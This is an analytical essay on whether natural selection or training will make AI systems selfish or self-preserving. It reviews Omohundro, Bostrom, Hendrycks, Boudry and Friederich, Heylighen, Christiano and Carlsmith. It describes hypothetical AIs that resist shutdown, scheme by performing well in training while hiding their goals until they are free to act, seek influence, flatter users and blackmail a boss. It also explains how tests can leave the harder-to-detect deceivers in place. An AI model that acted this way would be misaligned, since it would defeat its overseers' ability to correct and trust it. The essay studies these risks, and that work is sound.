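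He also extended the principle to corporations, cities, ecosystems and natural language. The extension to ecosystems is more doubtful. A forest has no utility function and does not copy itself the way trees do, so neither planning nor selection gives us reason to expect it to divide its resources efficiently. Williams made a similar objection to explanations that appeal to the good of the species.

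Omohundro treated evolved and planned things most alike in his Stanford talk, but he was discussing efficiency there, not survival. He also described a program that defended itself, but did not count it as a case of his drives. That autumn a malicious program called the Storm Worm had infected between 1 and 100 million computers. According to an announcement on the morning of the talk, it had apparently begun to retaliate against researchers who probed it, flooding their machines with traffic until the machines dropped off the internet.

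Omohundro mentioned the worm as one example of the poor state of software. Its programmers probably wrote it to retaliate. A program can protect itself because somebody wanted it to, without any planning of its own or a history of selection.

### Selfish genes and cooperation

Evolution took up much more of two talks that Omohundro gave early in 2009. In the abstracts, given in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) described how biologists were extending the "selfish gene" view to include cooperation and interactions at several levels of organisation. Cells joined to form bodies, and some animals to form hives. Each level needs a way to keep its members in line. A body has an immune system to deal with cancer, and a society has police and courts to deal with criminals.

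In a slide for the January talk, *Co-opetition in Biology, Economics, and AI*, Omohundro (2009) listed eight steps from replicating molecules to human language under the heading "Evolution has a direction". The steps did happen, but only in some lineages. Bacteria did not become less common when other cells joined together. Like Butler's series from minerals to machines, the list gives the order of the steps without explaining why the next one should come.

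However, Omohundro did not make AI the ninth step. He began his slides on machines by remarking that people will design the machines at first and that the machines will then improve themselves. He wrote that they will make themselves more rational because later changes to their own design will need clear goals, which is the planning argument again.

The slides come closest to merging evolution with planning when they discuss the resources needed to choose an action. Working out the best action in full usually takes too many, so real systems approximate it with methods that need fewer. Omohundro described these methods as having three parts: a source of diversity, a selection mechanism and an updating mechanism. In his example, evolution, these are random mutation, natural selection and differential reproduction.

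Like evolution, a chess program that generates several moves, scores them and plays the best has a source of options and a filter. But the program filters by the chance of winning, while evolution filters by the number of descendants. A method that approximates rational choice when judged by descendants may do badly when judged by the chance of winning. If we say that evolution is approximately rational, we have to add which goal it approximately serves, and that need not be the goal of any individual animal.

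On another slide, he wrote "Competition pushes systems toward economic rationality", without his 2008 qualification that competition corrects only the weaknesses that rivals are exploiting. Taken alone, the sentence could be a selection argument. But later in the talk he contrasted evolution with animals that deliberate, noting that evolution doesn't look ahead "but they do". He added that animals that choose their mates deliberately can greatly speed up evolution. Here he treated selection and planning as separate processes, one of which can affect the other.

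### Competition without selection

Omohundro's 2009 talks also discuss rivalry between superintelligent machines, which readers could easily mistake for natural selection. He argued that a machine without rivals would tend to make itself compact and use energy efficiently. Conflict with rivals would also affect its shape, because each machine would make its structure complicated so that the others would waste resources trying to sense, represent and predict it.

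The idea depends on some problems being much easier to pose than to solve. Multiplying 53 by 61 is quicker than finding the two factors of 3,233, and the gap becomes enormous for numbers hundreds of digits long. A weak machine could therefore set puzzles that would take a stronger machine more resources to solve than it would gain. Omohundro said that this appears to let some weaker machines coexist with stronger ones, assuming that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check. Mathematicians widely believe this assumption but have not proved it.

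Each machine disguises itself because it foresees what the others would do, so this can happen without any machine being destroyed or leaving copies. He called the result "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought the waste would give all sides a reason to look for peace. The measures on his slides include limited surveillance and machines that reveal their source code to each other.

His 2013 essay describes competition changing machines' goals, again without selection. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that it promoted a marketer's products. A system defeated in war might agree to new goals that kept some of its old ones, to avoid being destroyed. In each case the system accepts the change because the alternative is worse by its present standards. Under selection, the defeated systems would disappear and others with different goals would replace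 them. Someone comparing the population before and after might see the same change whether systems had altered their goals or been replaced.

In his 2013 essay, Omohundro described copying as a means of protection. A system might spread its copies over many places, so that losing one would matter less. But he expected each copy still to protect itself in most cases, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. For example, a robot might be sure that it will go on playing chess, but think there is a one-in-ten chance that its copy has been corrupted. If an uncorrupted robot would win 100 games, it expects 100 wins from itself and 90 from the copy. It therefore has a reason to prefer its own survival if only one of them can keep running.

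He also wrote that rational systems are "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. In physics, an attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. The metaphor suits his argument because each system moves towards rationality by changing itself. Under natural selection, each system would stay as it was, and those closest to being rational would multiply.

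In his 2016 post, Omohundro answered the critics directly. He granted that it is especially easy to see why evolution rewards reproduction, but wrote that "these drives are not restricted to systems that have evolved". His critics suspected him of giving machines the instincts of evolved creatures. When he loosely claimed in the same post that the drives apply to bacteria, he made the opposite mistake of explaining an evolved creature's behaviour as if it were a planner's.

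### Bostrom and Yudkowsky

In 2012, Bostrom argued that an artificial intelligence could be much less like a human in its motives than an intelligent alien would be, because the machine need not have evolved. An alien presumably would have evolved, he reasoned, so we shouldn't be very surprised if it cared about food, injury, predators or its offspring.

Bostrom denied that a machine must share the motives of evolved creatures, which removes the selection argument's usual grounds for expecting a machine to want to live. He then predicted that machines would protect themselves anyway, because survival helps with most final goals. After that denial, he could hardly have based the prediction on evolution. He had written about evolution in a separate 2004 paper on the future of humanity, but his case for instrumental convergence rests on planning and does not rely on selection.

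Bostrom quoted a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky made fun of a related mistake. Old science-fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky thought people who made this mistake had not considered the alien's mind. They found the woman attractive, took this to be a property of the woman herself, and assumed the monster would notice it too.

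Someone who expected a machine to fear death because they fear it themselves would be making a similar mistake. Yudkowsky had also argued in 2007 that neither corporations nor self-copying nanodevices would evolve complex adaptations, so he was hardly relying on selection to give machines complex ways of surviving. On this evidence, he too kept the arguments separate, and he was more sceptical than most about what selection could do outside biology.

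### Where the selection wording persisted

People kept using the older argument from natural selection after Omohundro and Bostrom offered another. Sutskever, for example, said that if people program advanced AI incorrectly, natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first. He relied on selection, not planning, but he left out most of what a selection argument needs. Selection needs a variety of systems that get copied, so it cannot act on one badly programmed system. Perhaps he thought that programming errors would supply the variety and that companies would do the copying. Even then, his prediction requires that the systems which put their own survival first leave the most copies.

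The charge of mixing the arguments fits Hendrycks better, because he supported a prediction about selection with the remark that systems must keep functioning to achieve their goals. Boudry and Friederich separate the arguments more carefully in *The Selfish Machine?*, where they describe two replies to people who say that machines will not crave dominance because they have not evolved. One reply is instrumental convergence, which they credit to Omohundro, Bostrom and Turner and leave outside the scope of their paper, which is about natural selection. They also suggest "biomorphism" as a better word than "anthropomorphism" for the mistake of assuming that machines have an animal's hunger for power, since that hunger is not unique to humans.

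Boudry complains that commentators on AI risk pay too little attention to evolution. That complaint fits Omohundro and Bostrom better than the charge that they confused evolution with planning. Omohundro discussed evolution at length in 2009 to learn how living things came to cooperate, but he did not ask there whether selection among machines might undo the goals their designers had given them.

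## Does the development of AI amount to natural selection?

Selection could undo the work of a machine's designers only if machines undergo selection. Some writers say that AI lacks the instincts evolution gave animals because it has no evolutionary past. Others say that AI is evolving now, as companies copy the systems that do best. A third group compares AI to dogs, which evolved while people chose which of them could breed.

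### Machines without ancestors

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that machines have no craving for dominance because they never evolved. They traced that craving to the survival instinct, which they considered separate from intelligence. "Intelligence does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it," they wrote, as quoted in the newsletter Turing Post. According to the newsletter, they added that the urge to dominate correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

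A chess program can beat the world champion, but it does not resist being shut down. Anyone who expects a more intelligent program to resist has to explain where its desire to survive would come from if the program didn't inherit it and no programmer wrote it in.

Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on machines having evolved, so this objection doesn't affect it. In a passage that Boudry quotes, LeCun says that survival and intelligence are separate in AI, so intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". But such a goal can be enough to give a planning machine a reason to stay on.

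Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave this line of reasoning aside. In a summary of their paper published in February 2025, Boudry wrote that he had come to think talk of AI "goals" is misleading, but he left his reasons for a later essay.

Zador and LeCun's point is stronger against the selection argument, but it concerns only the past. A machine without ancestors can still have descendants.

### Hendrycks's two premises

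Hendrycks argues about those descendants. His case has two premises:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in the development of AI.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Strictly, his premise about what may happen supports only the conclusion that they may be selfish. Elsewhere in the paper, he says only that evolution "could" have this result.

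To support the second premise, he argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. AI systems will vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New systems will resemble old ones, because developers reuse designs, data and training methods even when they train a system from scratch. Some designs will spread further than others, because more people will adopt or imitate them. He adds that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than years, and that machines might one day go through several generations in a few minutes.

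Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Selfishness is therefore an as-if goal, meaning that the system acts as though it aimed to spread its information. An AI that takes over a clerk's work and leaves the clerk without a job has behaved selfishly in this sense, even if it has no concept of a clerk.

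He expects competition to favour selfish systems because they have more options. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can sometimes also steal a trade secret. If it makes more money, other companies will copy it.

In a magazine article that year, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, Hendrycks (2023) applied this reasoning to sceptics' question of why we couldn't simply turn off a dangerous AI. He replied that it might belong to another country, or run a power grid that we can't do without. But he thought selection was a more fundamental obstacle, because "we will select against AIs that are easy to turn off". In the longer paper he compares an AI that is simple to deactivate with one that is built into an organisation's daily work.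 He argues that people will deactivate the first more often, leaving the second running.

Hendrycks is right that programs that are hard to remove lose fewer customers, but how common a program becomes also depends on how often it is copied. Suppose two payroll programs start with 1,000 customers each. Every year 10 per cent of customers drop the program that is easy to remove, and 2 per cent drop the one that is tangled up with their other software. If each program also gains new customers at 20 per cent a year, the tangled one will have about 5,200 customers after ten years and the easy one about 2,600. But if buyers ask in advance how hard each program is to remove, and the tangled one therefore gains only 8 per cent a year, it will have about 1,800 customers, fewer than the easy one. Hendrycks's claim therefore holds where buyers don't know or don't care how hard it will be to leave.

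Neither payroll program resists anything, and Hendrycks's argument doesn't require resistance. In an appendix he distinguishes his view, which he calls "fitness convergence", from instrumental convergence. He thinks a machine obsessed with paperclips would do badly among rivals without the obsession. He also accepts that selfishness, as he defines it, doesn't always include self-preservation, since an agent can spread its information by sacrificing itself for others like it. This weakens his prediction about the off switch, because an AI with a million copies running elsewhere loses very little when somebody turns one of them off.

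### Dogs and spaniels

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet people have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and a dog that attacks a person is often killed for it or not bred.

They conclude that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His premise that natural selection tends to produce selfishness is plausible for blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. His premise that AI undergoes natural selection is plausible in the minimal sense, which covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including deliberate breeding by people. The argument needs one sense throughout, but he has not shown that AI undergoes blind selection, and dogs are a counterexample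 to the claim that minimal selection tends to produce selfishness.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this test, Boudry and Friederich say, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are more thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other language models in the wild and reproduced. Boudry adds that when a chatbot encourages suicide, or urges a journalist to leave his wife, its makers hurry to correct it.

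A domesticated population is not necessarily safe, because its traits depend on what its breeders want. Breeders have selected some dogs for fighting, and an army that wanted a lethal AI could select for lethality while keeping full control of the AI's reproduction.

We may learn little from calling something "selfish", as the cocker spaniel shows. Boudry and Friederich think it is technically true but gratuitous to say that spaniel genes manipulate people into copying them by giving dogs floppy ears and soft fur, because we already know that breeders like floppy ears. Nor does it follow that the spaniel wants power.

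Some of Hendrycks's examples resemble the spaniel. He counts it as selfish behaviour when an AI is so charming or funny that people grow attached to it and protest at any suggestion of destroying it. He has reason to worry about this, since people might keep an AI that they ought to shut down. But he uses "selfish" both for an AI that survives because its owners are fond of it and for one that seizes control, and these are very different.

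Hendrycks had also considered the difference between natural and artificial selection, and decided that it was not useful. He argued that people mostly select what helps them keep up with their rivals, so nearly all commercial AI development can count as natural selection. He cited Godfrey-Smith's remark that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology, but reply that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting what traits will evolve. They are right that meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't settle whether AI will be selfish. But Hendrycks's point remains that competition may keep developers from choosing freely which traits to select.

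Boudry acknowledges that domestication also has limits. Cattle, sheep and pigs are more docile than their wild ancestors, but after thousands of years of breeding they still struggle at slaughter. This is probably because farmers choose which sheep to breed by their wool, growth and ease of handling, and a sheep that fights at the slaughterhouse has already had any lambs it will have. Breeding changes the traits that affect breeders' choices and may leave others unchanged.

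Boudry thinks an AI should not have even a hint of an instinct for self-preservation. He illustrates this with a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten and recommends cuts of its own shoulder to the diners. If Zador and LeCun are right that AI never evolved a survival instinct, it is easier to avoid that instinct in AI than to remove it from cattle.

### Whether competition makes products dangerous

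Hendrycks thinks competition leaves people little choice. A manager might prefer a cautious assistant, but if her rivals do better with a reckless one, she may have to use it too. He cites the history of AI as evidence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. AlphaZero taught itself to play better chess, but people find its methods much harder to interpret. Large language models then acquired abilities their makers had not expected, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb. At each step, he says, developers gave up some understanding and control in return for better performance.

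This is good evidence that competition can cost us transparency. It is weaker evidence about selfishness, since ChatGPT gained nothing by explaining bombs.

Boudry and Friederich answer with examples from two other risky industries. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, revelations of security failures led to expensive settlements and helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy and even counting accidents, although critics had predicted that competition between suppliers would erode safety standards.

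Aviation and nuclear power support slightly different conclusions. Airline passengers choose the airline and sit in the plane, so aviation shows that customers can select for safety when they bear the danger themselves. Someone who switches on a lamp can't tell which power station supplied it. Boudry attributes the safety of nuclear power mainly to the technology itself and to public fear of radiation, which brought strict rules. This example shows that governments can impose safety when customers don't bear the danger themselves.

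Many buyers of AI will be less like the passenger. If a company's marketing agent deceives the public, the public is harmed and the company may keep the profit. Hendrycks makes a similar comparison with successful companies that pollute.

He too regards aviation as a model. He notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in twenty years, credits the regulator that approves aircraft designs, and wants something similar for AI. But he says that aviation's rules are "written in blood", because officials learned from crashes, and that AI needs its rules before accidents happen. Both sides therefore agree that rules can change what competition rewards, but they disagree about what it will reward if the rules are late or poor.

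Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, while a general-purpose AI might help a terrorist make a weapon or a government crush its opponents. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system will also face many kinds of test, and that none of this amounts to pressure in favour of selfishness. On competition between countries, Boudry says that even a hostile state, which may want robots that kill on command, has no use for an AI that disobeys it or kills its maker.

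### Traits that breeders cannot see

Selection by people can go wrong if they don't understand what they are selecting. AI developers can't read most of what goes on inside a large neural network, so their choices might seem nearly as blind as nature's. Boudry and Friederich answer that for most of history breeders knew nothing about DNA either. Breeding sometimes had surprising results, such as a new variety of potato that turned out to be poisonous, but breeders still managed to produce docile dogs.

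Comparing AI development to dog breeding is reassuring only for faults that people can observe. A breeder can notice that a dog bites without understanding its genes, but people training an AI may not notice when its answers are false. Hendrycks points out that people who train an AI by rewarding true answers can reward only the answers they believe are true. Where the AI knows more than they do, it may do better by telling them what they expect to hear. An AI that seems useful can therefore spread as well as one that is useful, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

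An AI that understood its situation might work out which traits its developers reject and hide them until it was safe to stop. Boudry and Friederich call this close to circular as an explanation of how AI becomes selfish, because an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some. They add that natural selection could produce such aims only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last, without the developers ever noticing and selecting against it. They know of no good reason to expect that.

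This is a fair reply to the selection argument, but it doesn't make deception unlikely. An AI could have something to hide for reasons unrelated to evolution, such as planning for a goal. Boudry and Friederich say their argument does not rule out catastrophes that arise this way. They claim only that natural selection would not be the cause.

### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model of the argument in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and he did not see how a string of verbal arguments could support such a figure. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and he wanted this one to include two assumptions.

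One of Cowen's arguments was that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on. Some buyers may want ruthless assistants, but he doubted that most would, since most people don't look for ruthlessness when hiring.

A simple model shows the effect this assumption can have. Suppose that each docile AI in use this year leads to 1.2 in use next year. A grasping AI earns its users more by cutting corners, so it leads to 1.5, or to none if its users notice the corner-cutting and drop it. If *p* is the chance that they notice in a given year, each grasping AI leads on average to 1.5 × (1 − *p*) the next year, which is more than 1.2 only if *p* is below 0.2. The grasping type gains on the docile type by 12.5 per cent a year if users notice one time in ten, but falls behind by 12.5 per cent a year if they notice three times in ten.

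The numbers are invented, but the disputes about markets, opacity and deception are largely about how big they really are. Fiercer competition makes cutting corners more profitable, which raises the 1.5. Opacity and deception lower *p*, while inspections and lawsuits raise it. If users notice the fault but don't mind because it harms someone else, the effect is the same as if they hadn't noticed. Cowen is right that pleasing people is a strong form of selection, but in this model it fails to remove the fault if users overlook it more than four times in five.

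Cowen also assumed that people can use contracts to give AIs reasons to behave well. Economists study such contracts for cases in which one party, the agent, works for another who can't watch everything it does. If a landowner lets a farmer keep the whole harvest in return for a fixed rent, the farmer will work as hard as if he owned the land. This suits a farmer who doesn't mind risk. One who fears a bad year will prefer to pay a lower rent and give up part of the harvest, and he will work a little less hard. Cowen thought people might get similar results from AIs, and that if AIs shirked altogether we might stop investing in them.

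A contract of this sort works only on machines that plan for goals and want what the contract offers. Buying the AIs that please us can shape even machines that want nothing. Hendrycks's paper refers to the Price equation but does not use it to calculate how strong selection on AI would be, and the reply by Boudry and Friederich also argues in words.

### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost control of AI's reproduction. Just as an animal goes feral when it escapes and chooses its own mates, an AI would go feral if it copied itself without human supervision, as computer viruses do. Researchers now test AI systems for this ability. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could begin. The two philosophers expect that AIs with such a history might seek dominance and resist attempts to switch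 them off.

Boudry and Friederich borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army trying to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight in a walled jungle for control of a factory, and the winners program the factory to build more robots like themselves. The robots become faster, cleverer and deadlier. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that somebody might set up such a contest on purpose, or that human error might release AIs into a feral state.

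Escape alone may not be enough for AIs to evolve by natural selection. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves without variation, so the successful ones spread but do not improve. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that very capable feral AIs would leave their future to blind selection. Such AIs might plan their own successors, as engineers plan a new aircraft. Each AI would then control the development of its own line, but not of its rivals' lines.

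Hendrycks describes a slower way to lose control, without any AI escaping. Companies find that their AIs make few mistakes, so they stop checking the AIs. They let AIs hire staff, run other AIs and eventually develop new ones. The AIs then change fastest where the original programmers constrained them least. Boudry and Friederich's test is who controls reproduction, and by that test such AIs would have gone feral without leaving the data centre. Many house cats became half-wild in the same way, without escaping, because their owners never controlled their breeding.

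Working on the paper changed both philosophers' minds a little. According to Boudry, Friederich now worries less that evolution will produce selfish AI, though he still fears other kinds of disaster. Boudry, who was less worried to begin with, now takes the evolutionary scenarios more seriously but still sees no sign that we are heading for one soon.

### Selection for usefulness

In August 2026, Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, defended the position that Zador and LeCun had taken and also argued against instrumental convergence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) begins with the fact that an organism must keep rebuilding itself or die. Selection has therefore given organisms internal checks that act before they die, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen finds nothing like this in a language model. If the electricity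 failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore the supply.

He accepts that AI undergoes a kind of selection, but says this selection favors usefulness to people. He cites Boudry and Friederich in support, and concludes that AI will tend to be submissive. The danger he sees is flattery, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's delusions until the user is seriously ill. Hendrycks also expects AIs to tell people what they want to hear, and for much the same reason, but he lists this among the traits that help AIs spread at our expense. They disagree more about whether to call the result of selection selfish than about what that result will be.

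Heylighen also says that language models absorb human values from the texts on which they train. This weakens the argument from AI's lack of ancestors, because the people who wrote those texts did evolve, and most of them wanted to go on living. A model could pick up something like that wish by imitation. Heylighen calls what models learn "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values, but acquired preferences can still affect what a model does.

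Heylighen argues against instrumental convergence by appealing to what AI researchers call the frame problem, which is that nobody can examine every sequence of events an action might set off. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world offers far more. A machine that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, and it would never finish. Language models avoid the problem, he says, by considering only steps that are plausible given what people have written, and no plausible plan for a paperclip factory uses people as raw material.

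But chess programs beat every human player while pursuing a single goal, and they do it without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. They look some way ahead and estimate which positions are good. Heylighen grants that computing power helps with well-structured problems like chess, but argues that real life is different. Even in real life, though, a robot doesn't need a list of every possible obstacle to notice a hand reaching for its plug.

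Plausibility also doesn't rule out harmful steps. Heylighen himself imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for evidence to blackmail the user's boss with. He expects training can prevent anything so obviously wrong. But the AI in his example turns to blackmail to achieve a goal that a person gave it, without having rivals, ancestors or a wish to survive.

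## Selection acting on systems that already have goals

Heylighen's blackmailing AI had a goal but no rivals. Other AIs can have both a goal and rivals, because their makers can train them against a score, copy them, or replace them with systems that do better. An AI's goal then explains what it does, while selection explains why systems like it are still running. Goals and selection can combine even during training, before anyone uses the system.

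### What training selects

A neural network contains a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Developers usually set the weights by gradient descent, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. Its trainers want an output of 6 when the input is 2. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2. One training step might raise *w* to 1.8, for an output of 3.6, and the next might raise it to 2.28, for an output of 4.56. After enough steps *w* will be very close to 3.

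Gradient descent changed a single network's weight from 1 to 1.8. This isn't natural selection, because gradient descent copies nothing and has no competing lineages. The whole change falls in the second term of the Price equation, as it did when engineers widened the phone screens.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "selection" in a looser sense than natural selection. It defines selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve by influencing how they adapt to the demands of their environment. The paper counts gradient descent as the most salient of these pressures on today's most powerful AI systems, because this process affects which behaviours a network keeps or loses. But it compares gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and evolution to the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, who influence which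 models people use, copy or ban.

A dog that learns to sit for biscuits may be a closer comparison than a developing embryo, because the trainer's rewards come from outside the dog. Training can also rid the dog of its habit of jumping up at visitors without any dog dying or failing to breed.

Gradient descent also resembles selection because both are searches. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) describes learning algorithms as searches through possible weights, and planning algorithms as searches through possible plans. It calls a system an optimizer only if the system itself searches for options that score highly on an objective it represents. Selection made the bacterium good at avoiding poison, but the bacterium is not an optimizer because it does no such search. A trained network may likewise have only habits that scored well in training, or it may plan for a goal as the chess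 robot does. That goal may differ from the one its developers had in mind when they chose the score.

### How an influence-seeker could score well

In a post called *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that training could produce systems that seek influence. He meant influence of every kind, including control of an army. His argument has four premises:

1. Training searches through many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well.
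2. As AI improves, some of the systems it finds will understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour to a goal.
3. Influence is useful for a wide variety of goals, and scoring well is a good way to get it.
4. The goal that developers intend is a much narrower target than the set of goals for which influence is useful.

If these are true, the score can't tell an influence-seeker from a system with the intended goal, and training may produce the influence-seeker.

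Suppose three assistants that book travel have different goals. One aims to give travellers good trips, one to have people play as many games of chess as possible, and one to have many copies of itself running. All three know that the developers will release assistants that book well and delete the rest, so they all book as well as they can and get the same marks. A fourth assistant has the same chess goal but doesn't know about the deletions. It books chess tournaments for travellers who wanted a honeymoon, and training corrects it. Training doesn't change the other chess assistant, because that one understands its position and books well.

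This argument takes its first premise from selection and its third from decision theory. In a comment under the post, Christiano wrote that he was mostly worried about influence-seeking that emerges through selection during training, rather than about someone giving a system a goal for which influence happens to be useful. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman compared influence-seeking systems to living things, which are adapted to survive and expand because those that try to expand tend to do so.

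Shulman's comparison fits what might happen after release better than it fits training. During training, the assistant that wants copies of itself and the one that wants good trips get the same scores, so training favors neither, just as natural selection favors neither of two equally fit variants.

Christiano also described a case in which training could actively increase influence-seeking. Suppose an assistant believes that long answers are better, but the people who rate its answers prefer short ones. Training could correct its idea of a good answer, or it could make the assistant care more about staying in use, so that it works out what the raters like. Either change would shorten the answers and raise the score. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried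 hard to prevent it.

Four years later, Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examined a closely related argument at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses "schemer" for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. An AI that flatters its markers only because it wants high marks is not a schemer. A schemer must understand how its developers are training it, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness. It must also care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it, and see good performance as a way to gain power.

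Carlsmith is concerned mainly because performing well may be a good strategy for gaining power and, if it is, AIs with a very wide variety of goals would adopt it. His subjective estimate of the probability of scheming was about 25 per cent for an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation, if developers train it by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks.

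### Objections to the training argument

Training changes a network in small steps from wherever it starts, and favours some goals much more than others. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 possible goals would lead an assistant to make good bookings honestly, and the other 9,900 would lead it to scheme. If training picked goals at random, 99 per cent of assistants would be schemers, but because it doesn't, the proportion could be much higher or lower. Thorstad made a similar objection to the power-seeking theorem, and Carlsmith accepts that arguments based on the number of possible goals can go wrong by neglecting how strongly training acts on a system's goals.

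The order in which a system learns things also matters. A system can't scheme until it understands its situation, so until then training penalises goals that lower its score, as it did with the assistant that booked chess tournaments. By the time the system can scheme, it may already be doing roughly what its developers want. Christiano gave this as a reason for reassurance, but added that a system with an imperfect grasp of the intended goal could still become more influence-seeking later.

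Language models are also likely to grasp the intended goal early. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that they start by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they must understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness at a very early stage. This is a notable difference from natural selection, and it makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations. It does not guarantee that they will, since it is possible to understand honesty and still deceive people, as confidence tricksters do.

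John Maxwell, a reader of Christiano's post, raised the case of a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game. The score rewarded collecting power-ups, and the program collected them instead of finishing the race. Maxwell reasoned that an influence-seeker would have finished the race to persuade its makers to leave the simulation on. The case shows that a system can have the wrong goal and a high score without seeking influence, but it is not evidence about systems that know they have makers, because the program dealt only with the game.

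Scheming may also be a poor strategy. Suppose the chess-loving assistant can arrange ten games now, before training corrects it, or behave well and hope to arrange 1,000 games later. Waiting works only if its goal survives the rest of training and it then gains enough freedom to act on that goal. If the chances of these are one in five and one in fifty, it can expect only four games from waiting, so it should arrange the ten games now. If the chance of gaining enough freedom rises to one in five, it can expect 40 games and should wait.

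Carlsmith doubts that a schemer's goal would reliably survive, because training continues to change the network even when the network behaves well. He credits the researcher Katja Grace with a related objection. Once a system's score no longer depends on its final goal, that goal can drift, as the copied robots' goals could when they made no difference to copying. An AI that wanted only to survive, whatever its other goals became, would have no reason to mind the drift. But wanting only to survive is a more specific goal, so relying on it weakens the claim that almost any goal would lead to scheming.

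Scheming takes extra thought as well. A schemer must reason from its distant goal to its present task and look for opportunities to escape. If two assistants book equally well but one takes 2 per cent longer because it is considering when to betray its owners, the other will score higher on a measure that penalises slowness. Jan Kulveit, another commenter on Christiano's post, suggested suppressing influence-seeking in this way. Carlsmith thinks developers could increase the schemer's disadvantage by putting systems under time pressure, though he allows that it might be too small to matter beside everything else that affects training.

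### When developers discard what they catch

Natural selection in the strict sense can begin when developers train many versions of a system, test them, and build on those that pass. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* is about AIs that pursue things closely tied to success in training. One might want a high reward on its current task, and another might want its developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. Tests would probably expose the AI that wants reward, at least at first, because it should respond when testers tell it truthfully what they will reward. Redwood Research thinks AIs that seek influence would be harder to spot, and warns that removing easily noticed AIs could leave others that are harder to remove.

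Suppose developers train 1,000 versions of a system, of which 800 have the intended goal, 100 seek reward and 100 seek influence. A test catches 90 of the versions that seek reward but only 10 of those that seek influence. This reduces the share of versions with the wrong goal from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent, but 90 of the 100 faulty versions that remain seek influence, compared with half before the test. Christiano similarly argued that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence.

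He expected such systems to behave well until so much depended on them that people could not recover if many failed at once. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that the systems with the most influence would lose the most in a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police each other. Wei Dai, another reader, replied that at some point these systems might gain more, or gain it faster, by causing a catastrophe than by obeying the rules, like the Chinese military commanders who became warlords in the early twentieth century. Which of them is right depends partly on how planners behave when they compete.

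### Competition among planners

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom warned that competition might gradually eliminate what we value while continuing to produce complex and intelligent beings. People spend a lot of time on music, jokes, play and love, which may have helped our ancestors win mates and allies but might not help in an economy of minds that can copy themselves. Minds that did nothing but work could pay for more copies of themselves and displace the rest. Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of mind succeed in competition.

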